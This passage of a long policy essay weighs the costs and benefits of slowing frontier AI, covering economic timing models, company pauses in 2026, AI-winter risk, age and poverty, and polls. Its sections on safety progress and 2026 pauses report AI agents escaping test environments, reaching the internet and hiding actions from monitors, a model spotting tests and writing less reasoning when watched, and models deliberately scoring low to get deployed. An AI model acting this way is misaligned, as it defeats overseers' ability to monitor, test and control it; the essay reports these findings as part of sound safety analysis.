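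But if the only question is whether the benefits are worth 80 or 120 units, we would launch either way and waiting would be worth only 36. Uncertainty is a reason to wait only when the answer could change what we do. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a model of companies adopting AI. It adds that uncertainty can also make a small trial more attractive, because a trial limits losses and prepares the company to expand if the technology proves useful.

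We will learn some things about AI's benefits without building more powerful models. The phase 3 trial of rentosertib, for example, will help show whether today's AI can find good drug targets, but it will provide much weaker evidence about what a far more capable system could do.

Option value may also be small. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified some extra conservation but mattered far less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. The equivalent questions for AI are how many lives it would save and how dangerous it is.

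### Irreversible losses while we wait

The deaths during a delay are irreversible too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that "any loss is, in a sense, irreversible" because time moves only forwards. So calling one choice irreversible doesn't settle the matter. The OECD makes a similar point about climate change: governments may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions, but they also can't undo the warming that happens while they wait.

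In the example above, the fall from 100 units to 95 already includes the loss of people who die waiting. Their deaths are permanent, but the survivors can still decide to launch next year, whereas extinction would leave nobody to decide. This is a good reason for society to protect its ability to choose, but it offers little to a patient who will die before the choice is made.

Someone with a 50% chance of dying within the year would get only 0.8 × 50 = 40 units from waiting, no more than from launching now. They would also have less life to lose in a catastrophe, so an immediate launch could easily be better for them. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument for keeping options open can also fail when people are very unwilling to give up benefits now for larger ones later.

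Delay can also close off options. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, warns that waiting may gradually reduce the benefits or make us miss an important opportunity. Waiting is better than acting now only if we expect to be better informed when we decide later, or expect the action itself to have improved.

### Things we can learn only by using AI

The strongest argument against waiting for information is that the information may never come unless people use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) drops Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that the pace of learning doesn't depend on how widely people use AI. He argues that laboratory tests can't show how AI will affect jobs, education or the spread of misinformation, because these effects depend on how millions of people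 respond.

In Gans's model, the more people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second. Suppose each unit of use brings a benefit of 1, but also does damage of 2 if the technology is harmful. The table shows how much of it society should adopt at first, without discounting. (The conditions printed in his January 2024 draft don't quite follow from its payoffs, so these figures come directly from the payoffs.)

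| Chance that the technology is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, and adoption can be reversed | Learning by use, but adoption can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | All of it | All of it | 75% |
| 52% | None | All of it | 46% |
| 60% | None | All of it | None |

If the technology has a 60% chance of being harmful, using it brings an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period. But society then knows whether it is harmful and can stop if it is, so the second period brings an expected gain of 0.4. If adoption can't be reversed, someone who was inclined to adopt everything should start more slowly, while someone who was only slightly against it should try some.

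Gans is writing mainly about harms that people could survive and correct. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, unless people are already very worried, a pause is worthwhile only if they can use it to learn about the dangers. Nobody could learn from a test that killed everyone, so if the danger is extinction, the useful question is whether less powerful systems give warnings in time.

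People can sometimes learn from an AI system without its public release. The attack on Hugging Face, which helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down, happened during OpenAI's own testing. A rule that restricts deployment would preserve this kind of learning, while a rule that stops companies from building stronger systems would prevent some of it.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that people learn about both by expanding it and by letting time pass, but they can't reverse an expansion. In this model, the best policy for a regulator who doesn't know what companies know is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far companies may expand the technology in each period. The regulator raises the cap faster or slower as evidence arrives.

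This policy gives the best guaranteed result even if companies gain more from success than society does, or suffer less from failure. If a company chooses to go slower than the limit, it probably knows something that makes caution worthwhile. Regulators still have to decide how high the first limit should be from their own estimates of the benefits and the danger, because the theorem doesn't determine it.

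A regulator may also have to make promises before the evidence arrives. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan considers a regulator who promises both to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay progress by no more than a year. In his scenario, meeting the ceiling takes at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety research, and the deadline allows 30 months for all of development. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it is only half as productive as Gan assumes, meeting the ceiling takes at least 34 months, and the regulator must break one of the promises.

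### If both the benefits and the risk are doubtful

Someone who expects little benefit or harm from AI has no strong reason to prefer either pace. Suppose they think there is a 95% chance that AI will stall, and divide the other 5% equally between the two cases in which it becomes powerful. With the figures in the three-case table, a year's delay loses about 275,000 lives on average and saves 205,000. This slightly favours speed, but more than a third of the lives lost are ones that a stalled AI would have saved through its modest benefits. If those benefits were close to zero, waiting would be slightly better.

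For someone who doubts AI's largest promised benefits, ordinary effects may matter more than cures or extinction. Gans points to studies in which AI already makes workers more productive, especially those with less skill or experience, and thinks the harms are less certain. A sceptic who agrees will lean towards speed, while one more worried about misinformation, cyberattacks and lost jobs will lean towards caution, particularly where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

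The sceptic can also support preparing for a slowdown without supporting the slowdown itself. If AI stalls, society will have spent some money on tools for slowing AI that it never needed, but if the sceptic is wrong and AI becomes dangerous, governments will be able to slow it down.

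## Would waiting make AI safer, or put the benefits out of reach?

Every argument for waiting assumes AI will be safer at the end of the wait than at the start. It also assumes the wait will end, and some critics think a pause would be so hard to end that the benefits might never arrive.

### What the extra time is for

Amodei thinks the value of a delay depends on when it happens. He objected to the pause that campaigners called for in 2023 because researchers would have had little to do with the time. Models that year could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so researchers could not observe the behaviour that worried them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can do all these things, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

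This argument depends on the time between the first models worth studying and the first dangerous ones. The table uses invented dates to compare a one-year pause in 2023 with one in 2026.

| | First models worth studying | First dangerous models | Time to study them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 2026 | 2028 | 2 years |
| One-year pause in 2023 | 2027 | 2029 | 2 years |
| One-year pause in 2026 | 2026 | 2029 | 3 years |

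Both pauses delay the later benefits by a year, but only the second gives researchers an extra year with models they can learn from.

This reasoning applies only to research that needs capable models. Governments could have used an extra year in 2023 to write laws, train inspectors or start talks with China. Amodei himself lists public deliberation among the uses of extra time, and voters did not need better models to start deliberating.

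It also matters whether training stops or only slows. During a complete halt, researchers would study the same models for the whole year and might learn less and less from them. Slower progress would give them a series of models, each closer to the dangerous ones. In his November essay, Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the benefits, the threat from authoritarian states, and his belief that developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

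In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to notice if he is wrong. Without that explanation, Amodei's claim that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk is a well-informed personal judgement.

### How fast does safety work advance?

In their timing models, Binder and Bostrom often assume that safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 10% a year. Nobody has measured the real rate. Doing so would require knowing the chance of a catastrophe before and after the work.

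Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. There was plenty to fix, but the count doesn't measure how far the risk fell, because one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of trivial ones.

AI may also speed up safety research. In August 2026, automated alignment researchers (AI systems that run experiments on how to make models behave as people intend) mitigated ten target failures. This is encouraging, but people had already identified those failures, so the result is much weaker evidence about failures that nobody has noticed or that appear only in more capable models.

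Some methods for noticing failures are getting worse. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. Researchers have also caught models deliberately doing badly on tests after working out that a high score would keep them from being deployed. After a year of safety work, models might therefore only look safer, or they might be safer without anyone being able to prove it.

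Automation speeds up capabilities research as well as safety research. OpenAI says its agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, safety researchers get more done each month but have fewer months before dangerous models arrive. Anthropic tries to change this balance by letting safety and security researchers use a new model immediately, while capabilities researchers must wait 14 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety.

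The AI Futures Project doubts that a year or two is enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI doing some of the safety research. He calls the companies' plans for such research "nebulous". He and Amodei could both be right about a short slowdown, since cutting the risk from 20% to 10% would be a large reduction but would leave a risk that hardly anyone would call small. If AI would postpone 10% of deaths and only present lives count, that cut would also be far more than the 0.08 percentage points a one-year delay needs to break even.

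### What companies did with the time in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September, both times after failing to contain its own AI systems. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) covers the August pause, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives its length. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers the September pause. According to Amodei, Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November, did not follow an incident.

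| Slowdown | What stopped | For how long | What the company did | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second | Tightened security and ran more safety tests | OpenAI released Astra, although its testers could not tell whether it was safe |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Had AI agents try to break out of its test environments | The agents found unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed |
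| Anthropic, November to January | The start of pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model | At least six weeks | Moved staff to safety work and built more secure computing clusters | Not yet known |

The September pause is the best evidence that even a short halt can be useful. OpenAI's agents found ways to escape their closed environments, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI closed these routes before resuming training on 1 October. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

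That is OpenAI's account of its own work. On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research published further weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

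Better containment also solves only part of the problem, because it makes it harder for an agent to escape but doesn't stop the agent from trying. Eleven days was enough to repair software, but nobody has shown that a pause of that length can make a model's behaviour more trustworthy.

Anthropic intends its delay to address both problems. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others. If those 100 people did safety work for only the six weeks, they would add about as much as one person could do in 12 years. They will add much more if they stay.

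Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the day training begins. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its 26 October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, and that is a good reason to believe the delay is real. Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it has since paused the general release of new advanced models.

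### How much time did they buy?

Pausing one activity can delay dangerous AI by much less time than the pause lasts. Lifland's group used a model of AI progress to estimate the effects of several measures, including Anthropic's 14-day waiting period and a longer one.

| Measure | Delay to dangerous AI, or to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
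| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days | Not given |
| A 14-day waiting period for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A 60–90 day waiting period for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay has little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. A waiting period applies to every new model, so its effects add up. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. Nobody can check the estimates against experience yet.

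If the six-week pause delays AI by only about two or three days, the benefits will also arrive only slightly late. Suppose AI would eventually postpone 10% of deaths. A six-week delay would mean about 700,000 lives lost, but a delay of two or three days would mean 34,000 to 51,000. A critic who says the delay is too short to improve safety can't fairly blame the pause for six weeks of lost cures. The pause's main value may come from the people Anthropic moved to safety work, who can achieve much more in six weeks than in three days.

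A company can't slow down much further on its own without losing its lead. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind theirs. The year or two that Amodei wants is longer than either gap. He would need other companies to slow down too, and probably China, unless export controls on chips widened the American lead.

A lead will also disappear faster once AI does most of the research. Rodriguez explains that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month on it. A competitor with thousands of AI systems doing research around the clock might make several months' worth of progress, at today's pace, in that month. The later a company starts a long pause on its own, the more it therefore risks.

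In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a limited unilateral pause. One leading company would stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if no other company followed. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with every rival. If others did follow, the companies could agree on stricter terms.

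Anthropic had pledged in June to slow down if every rival did the same, and Tech Trenches dismissed this as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep. Irving's company would go first, so its promise would be tested immediately. If the attempt failed, the company would have lost ground by the time it gave up. No company has tried going first with a long halt, so we don't know whether rivals would copy it or take its customers.

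### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses "could do more harm than good". His list of possible failures includes development moving elsewhere, computing power building up, secrecy growing, and a temporary halt becoming permanent.

*Development could move elsewhere* if only some countries paused. The evidence for this is fairly good, though indirect. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and reportedly needed a fraction of the computing power to train. This shows that developers elsewhere can catch up, but not that they would overtake a paused leader, because catching up is often easier than making the next advance.

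The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China refused and was determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. That plan depends on the United States noticing quickly if the talks have failed.

Computing power could build up during a pause in training. Suppose a company normally doubles the computing power behind its best model every six months. After a one-year pause, it could go straight to a model with four times as much. The pause would then delay AI by less than a year, and researchers would lose the chance to study the model in between. This is plausible, but nobody has observed it after a long halt in AI.

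A cap on computing power that rises slowly would avoid a sudden jump. But the cap would become less effective as researchers found ways to train equally good models with less computing power, as DeepSeek reportedly did.

*Secrecy could grow* because a company that trained a model during a ban would have to hide it. No government has banned frontier training, so there is no evidence of a company doing this, but secrecy already appears to be a problem. Mowshowitz says Anthropic and OpenAI have not given outside evaluators all the access they promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A pause that relied on such evaluators would require giving them more access than they have now.

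### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

For anyone who wants AI's benefits, the most serious way a pause could fail is by never ending. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 30 November 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is likely. In this account, only two forces drive AI progress, Moore's law (the long trend towards more powerful chips) and rising investment. Investment works faster than Moore's law, which is slow, but it depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. Once a pause broke that momentum, investors would be hard to win back and an *AI winter*, a long period of little money and slow progress, would begin.

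Investors can change their minds quickly. Anthropic was worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November, and around $1.3 trillion less than two weeks later. But its shares rose about 7% on the morning its training delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay. Six weeks is also far too short to show how they would react to a pause of several years.

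Even if investment dried up, the argument supports a long delay better than a permanent one. If spending stayed flat while the computing power each dollar buys doubled every two years, developers would have ten times as much computing power after almost seven years. The field also recovered from AI winters in the 1970s and around 1990.

Even if it eventually ended, a long AI winter would be terrible for people who need the cures AI could bring. If a one-year pause had a 10% chance of lasting 11 years instead, the expected delay would be two years, and the expected number of lives lost would double. A 20-year winter would be almost as bad as a permanent one for someone aged 80, who would probably die before it ended.

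The fear that a pause would cause an AI winter conflicts with the fear that computing power would build up during it. If investors kept paying for data centres, developers could make a large, quick jump when the pause ended, but if investors left, little extra computing power would accumulate. A critic of pauses can worry about either outcome, but should not count the full harm of both.

Katja Grace (2026) had in effect replied to wolajacy's post twenty days before it appeared, in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She thinks there is little risk that society would stop AI and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time, because people would not forget something so valuable. She compares the worry to that of a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. She also objects to treating people today as so much better at deciding than later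 generations that we should run large risks to keep the decision for ourselves.

Supporters of a ban don't want it to be permanent. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it would be "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They deny that people must choose between taking the benefits now and never having them, because developers could take the time to do the job properly.

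These replies show that people would probably still want superintelligence after a pause, but not that governments would allow it. A worldwide ban would need inspectors and controls on chips, and the officials enforcing it might always find another reason to wait. Grace and wolajacy are both largely guessing about how likely that is, since neither offers data.

We can calculate how likely it would have to be to make a pause a mistake. Suppose launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, a pause would reduce that risk to *p*, and there is a chance *q* that the pause never ends. Ignoring the losses from delay, the pause gives a better chance of success if

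(1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*) > 0.80

This assumes that a world that never builds superintelligence is worthless. In the last column of the table, that world is half as good as one where superintelligence succeeds.

| Risk after the pause | Highest acceptable chance that it never ends, if that world is worth nothing | If that world is worth half as much as success |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 15% | 5.9% | 14.3% |
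| 10% | 11.1% | 25.0% |

Someone who expects a pause to improve safety only slightly should be very worried that it could become permanent. If they expect it to halve the risk, they can accept a substantial chance of permanence, especially if life without superintelligence would still be good. A pause with a fixed end date or a clear test for restarting should be less likely to become permanent than one that continues until everybody agrees.

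### Technologies that people slowed before

Genetic engineering is the most hopeful precedent for a pause. In 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. By 1982, US regulators had approved human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria. The halt lasted months, concerned a fairly specific danger, and did not prevent the medicine from being developed.

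But the biologists had few products to sell. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, but commercial rivals "rarely hold back". Its example is Boeing, which hid limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. Governments that want to slow a useful technology do not always succeed. In the 1990s, the US government tried to build support for limits on cryptography, but strong encryption is now standard in phones and web browsers.

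Genetically modified crops had a different history from insulin. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. Approvals later resumed, but European farmers still grow only one such crop commercially. Europe's caution outlasted the pause in approvals, but the technology continued to spread in North and South America.

Nuclear power comes closest to what wolajacy fears. US regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, and nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%. People still knew how to use it, and China kept building reactors, but many countries used far less nuclear power than they could have and burned more coal, which kills people through air pollution.

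Fear of accidents was only one reason the United States went more than 30 years without approving a new nuclear plant. Reactors were expensive, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and American companies were already cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Countries could also get electricity from other sources, whereas a patient with an incurable disease has no substitute for a cure. Governments would therefore face more pressure to resume AI development than they faced over reactors. But the nuclear example still weakens Grace's argument, because it shows that a country can go decades without approving a new plant even when the technology remains valuable and well understood.

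## Who bears the cost of slowing AI, and who bears the risk of speeding it?

A delay of several decades, like the gap in American nuclear power, would harm a healthy 20-year-old much less than an 80-year-old with heart disease. A catastrophe would kill them both, taking about 59 years of ordinary life from the 20-year-old and about nine from the 80-year-old. People who agree on the probabilities can therefore have different interests in the pace of AI, depending on their age, health, income and work.

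### The old, the sick and the young

Bostrom's timing model gives everyone the same yearly chance of dying, but he argues later in the paper that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. The old and the sick may not live to see a later, safer launch. People whose lives are bad lose less if a launch fails and gain more if it succeeds.

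He doesn't calculate separate dates for different ages, but his rule also works for one person. They should wait while the risk of catastrophe is above

(*h* − *m₁*) / (*h* + *k*)

where *h* is their own yearly chance of dying at the time of the launch, *m₁* is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and *k* is the speed of safety progress. In the United States, about 5.5% of 80-year-olds die within a year, and roughly 15% of 90-year-olds. The rate is below 0.1% at age 20 and about 0.4% in the late forties. The table applies these rates to a risk that starts at 50% and falls with *k* = 0.1.

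| Launch date | Risk at launch | Expected years of life, aged 80 now | Expected years of life, aged 20 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 | 700 |
| In 2.2 years | 40% | 734 | 840 |
| In 9.5 years | 19% | 480 | 1,130 |
| In 28 years | 3% | 9 | 1,320 |

The best date for the 80-year-old is about two years away, when the risk is still 40%. For the 20-year-old, it is about 28 years away. By then the 80-year-old would almost certainly be dead, having had only the nine years of life they could expect without AI.

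Illness can matter even more than age. Someone with a disease that kills 30% of patients a year should accept a launch at any risk below about 75%, so if the risk is 50%, they should want it immediately.

The 80-year-old's impatience depends on AI being able to reverse ageing. Suppose it could only treat diseases, giving them 15 more years instead of nine. An immediate launch with a 50% risk of death would then give them 7.5 years on average, less than the nine they already have, so they should refuse it.

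### Priority to the worst off

Many philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view called *prioritarianism*. Bostrom argues that this view shortens the best delay, because the people who get extra weight are mostly those who want an early launch. For the two people in the table, the best of the four dates is 9.5 years if their years count equally, but 2.2 years if the 80-year-old's years count double.

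But the 80-year-old isn't obviously worse off. They have fewer years left but have already lived 60 more than the 20-year-old. Bostrom thinks past years are the wrong measure. He imagines that there is only one dose of a therapy, and that a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will each die at 30 without it but could live to 50 with it. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because they have lived less.

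He finds it more plausible to compare the total length of people's lives. In rich countries, he suggests, the shortest total lives may belong to people now aged about 80, because younger people can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most people will. Giving these 80-year-olds priority would still favour speed. In poor countries, where more babies die, he says the answer is unclear without a detailed calculation.

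On the *full cup* view, a life of about seventy years is complete, and living longer adds little. This lengthens the best delay. Taken strictly, it means that the 80-year-old has nothing more to gain from a longer life, while the 20-year-old has 50 years that a failed launch could take away. At current US death rates, they can expect to live about 47 of those 50 years anyway, and a successful launch would raise this only to about 49. If the choice were now or never, they should refuse any risk above about 4%. Without the full cup view, the same person should accept a risk of up to 96%. (Neither figure includes a better quality of life, which Bostrom notes would still count.)

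Bostrom rejects the full cup view for a world with successful superintelligence. He suspects that people who think seventy years is enough are picturing the pain, loneliness and failing abilities that often come with old age, which superintelligence is supposed to remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. It found that more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

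The study is good evidence that very old people value staying alive even when they are ill, but weaker evidence that they would want an early launch. Someone who won't give up more than a month of life for better health may also refuse a 40% risk of losing all the time they have left.

### Does speed serve the poor?

Bostrom writes that life expectancy at birth can be over 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Poor countries have younger populations, which he says narrows the gap in average remaining years but doesn't close it. If poor people will die sooner, they have more to lose from a delay in AI development.

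This argument assumes that the benefits would reach them. Combination therapy turned HIV from a fatal disease into a manageable one in rich countries from 1996. At the end of 2003, only about 400,000 of the roughly six million people who needed it in low- and middle-income countries were taking it. Treatment took about twenty years to reach half of all people with HIV worldwide, and faster discovery would have done little to shorten that wait. The drugs at first cost more than $10,000 per patient a year, and they spread after Indian companies began selling copies for a few hundred dollars and rich governments paid for large treatment programmes.

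Access to AI is now very unequal. *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), an article in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color about a Gallup survey, reports that 79% of adults in Singapore have used AI, compared with 3% in Malawi, where only 12% have heard of it. These figures are a reason to doubt that poor countries would get the economic gains quickly. They don't show that Malawians would miss the cures, because people can benefit from a drug without using the AI that discovered it.

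A catastrophe would reach poor countries immediately. The next table extends Bostrom's formula to someone who shares the risk at launch but may receive the benefits late or not at all. Without AI, this person has 40 years left to live, and *k* is again 0.1.

| When the benefits reach this person | Highest risk at which to launch, if success brings 1,400 years | If success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
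| Immediately | 19.4% | 6.7% |
| After ten years | 19.3% | 5.6% |
| Immediately, but with only a 10% chance of getting them | 15.5% | 1.0% |
| Never | Never launch | Never launch |

If AI brings centuries of life, the best launch date for someone who gets the treatment ten years late is almost the same as for someone who gets it immediately, because a later launch would make both wait longer. Even a small chance of such a huge benefit would be worth a large risk. If AI brings only 20 extra years, someone who will probably never get the treatment should accept almost no risk. The claim that speed helps the poor is therefore fairly strong if AI ends ageing and almost everyone eventually benefits, but much weaker if AI produces ordinary, expensive medicines. Getting an existing medicine to poor patients a year sooner helps them as much as discovering it a year sooner, without adding to the risk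 from AI.

Poor people in rich countries would probably wait less for new medicines. They might also gain more than their richer neighbours from the same percentage rise in income, as in Jones's model, but only if their incomes rise too. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) found that at most a quarter of people in each of 37 countries expected AI to narrow the gap between rich and poor. In the United States, around four in ten or more expected the gap to widen.

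Poorer voters seem less worried than richer ones that AI will increase inequality. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 37% of voters earning under $50,000 expected it to do so, compared with 49% of those earning more.

### Workers, investors and developers

If AI develops more slowly, workers whose jobs it could do have more time to earn and retrain. Suppose a 58-year-old truck driver plans to retire at 65. If self-driving trucks replaced him in five years, he would lose two years' wages, and a two-year delay would prevent that loss. A 25-year-old driver would also earn two more years' wages but would still need a new trade. The older driver therefore has a reason to want a delay, which would protect his wages, even though he also has a reason to want faster progress in medicine.

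A slowdown could also hurt workers if AI would otherwise make them more productive and raise their pay as a result, but most people don't expect this to be the main effect. In 34 of the 37 countries Pew surveyed, more people expected AI to lead to fewer jobs than to more. In some of them, including France, India and Indonesia, young adults were more worried than people over 50. TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* describes a poll in which Americans expected high earners and technology companies to benefit and saw low-paid workers as at risk. These polls measure expectations, which may turn out to be wrong.

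Delay costs investors money even if every profit eventually arrives. At a discount rate of 10%, delaying all of a company's future profits by a year cuts its value by about 9%. For a company worth $2 trillion, as Anthropic was on its first day of trading, that is about $180 billion. A company that slows down alone can lose much more because its rivals, as Rodriguez explains, can use each week to win over its customers, investors and best researchers.

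Developers and their shareholders would also get an unusually large share of the gains from success. Suppose a successful launch is worth 10 units to an ordinary person and 30 to a shareholder, who gets a fortune in addition to the same cures. Each would lose 100 units by dying. The ordinary person should then accept a risk of death of up to 9%, and the shareholder up to 23%. At a 15% risk, shareholders would gain from a launch that almost everyone else should refuse.

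A company may collect only a small part of what its cures are worth to patients, which by itself would make it more cautious than patients would like. But its losses in a catastrophe are limited to its own value, while everyone else could die. Bostrom acknowledges that participants in a successful launch might gain disproportionate "profits and glory" and that citizens of the leading country might do better than others, but he leaves these questions out of his analysis.

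Future generations would lose little from a short delay but could lose everything from extinction, and they can't vote or hold shares. Barnett disputes part of this in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, arguing that if AI replaced humanity, intelligence that began on Earth could still spread through the universe, so the people harmed would be the eight billion alive now. If he is right, the case for caution based on the distant future is weaker, but the danger to the groups above is no smaller.

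### Nobody has consented to either pace

Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. The unequal rewards strengthen his case, since the companies deciding how fast to go are deciding for people who would share fully in the danger but get almost none of the profits.

Supporters of speed can reply that patients haven't consented to a delay either. *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry, describes their argument as the "invisible graveyard" of people whom faster progress might have saved and whom nobody counts. If a government slows AI, some of those people will die because of a decision they had no say in.

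This reply shows that a demand for unanimous consent would rule out a slowdown as well as a launch, but not that the two are equally hard to justify. A dying patient who tries an unproven drug endangers nobody else, but a launch would endanger everyone. A commenter on *The costs of caution* compares AI to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses or bacteria more dangerous in order to study them. Society can choose not to run such experiments, even if some patients then get a treatment too late.

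The comparison is fair while the cure is uncertain, but it becomes less convincing as the cure gets closer. A regulator who withholds a drug that plainly works does much more to a patient than one who slows research that might eventually lead to a drug. Most of the cures AI companies promise are still much more like the second case.

### What people say they want

Since unanimous consent is impossible, we can at least ask what most people prefer. Several 2026 polls asked Americans whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace.

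| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February | US adults | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| Blue Rose | 11 March | 6,594 people in online panels | 57% | 26% | 2% |
| Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May | US adults | 71% | Not given | 2% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | US adults | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), Blue Rose Research (2026), YouGov (2026) and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The rise in "too slow" answers from 2% to 8% may not be a real change of opinion. About one person in six was unsure in the first two polls, while the three answers in AP-NORC's poll add up to 99%. People who might have said "not sure" elsewhere probably chose one of those three.

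Americans want this slower pace even though many believe in the medical benefits. In a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026), most thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. Respondents generally preferred to slow it down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57% of Americans expected AI to help medical research, but 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

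The wording of a poll question can change the public's apparent preference. In the Fox poll of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten chose careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In a global survey that Google published, 58% thought that fostering AI innovation in science and medicine was more important than protecting industries through regulation. Choosing medicine over the interests of industries is easier than choosing it over safety.

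Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) came closer to asking about a real trade-off. Its February survey of 1,741 registered voters found general support for rules that favour safety and data security, even if they slow development. But none of these questions measured how many deaths from disease people would accept for a given cut in the risk of catastrophe, so we can't use the answers to choose among Bostrom's dates.

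If people followed his reasoning about age, older Americans should want a faster pace than younger ones. The evidence is mixed:

- In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of people under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over, according to Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*. The Fox poll found a similar pattern.
- A later YouGov poll, from 29 May to 1 June, found the reverse. Only 18% of people aged 45 and over thought the pace was about right, compared with 28% of younger adults.
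- In May 2025, 91% of Baby Boomers wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", compared with 74% of Generation Z, in an Axios Harris poll described in AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025).

CBS found that views didn't closely follow age. Bostrom warned that people's stated preferences might not match their interests as he defines them, because they may disagree about the facts or care about their grandchildren. His caveat is reasonable, but it also means he can't claim that older people support an early launch. Most of them say AI is already moving too fast.

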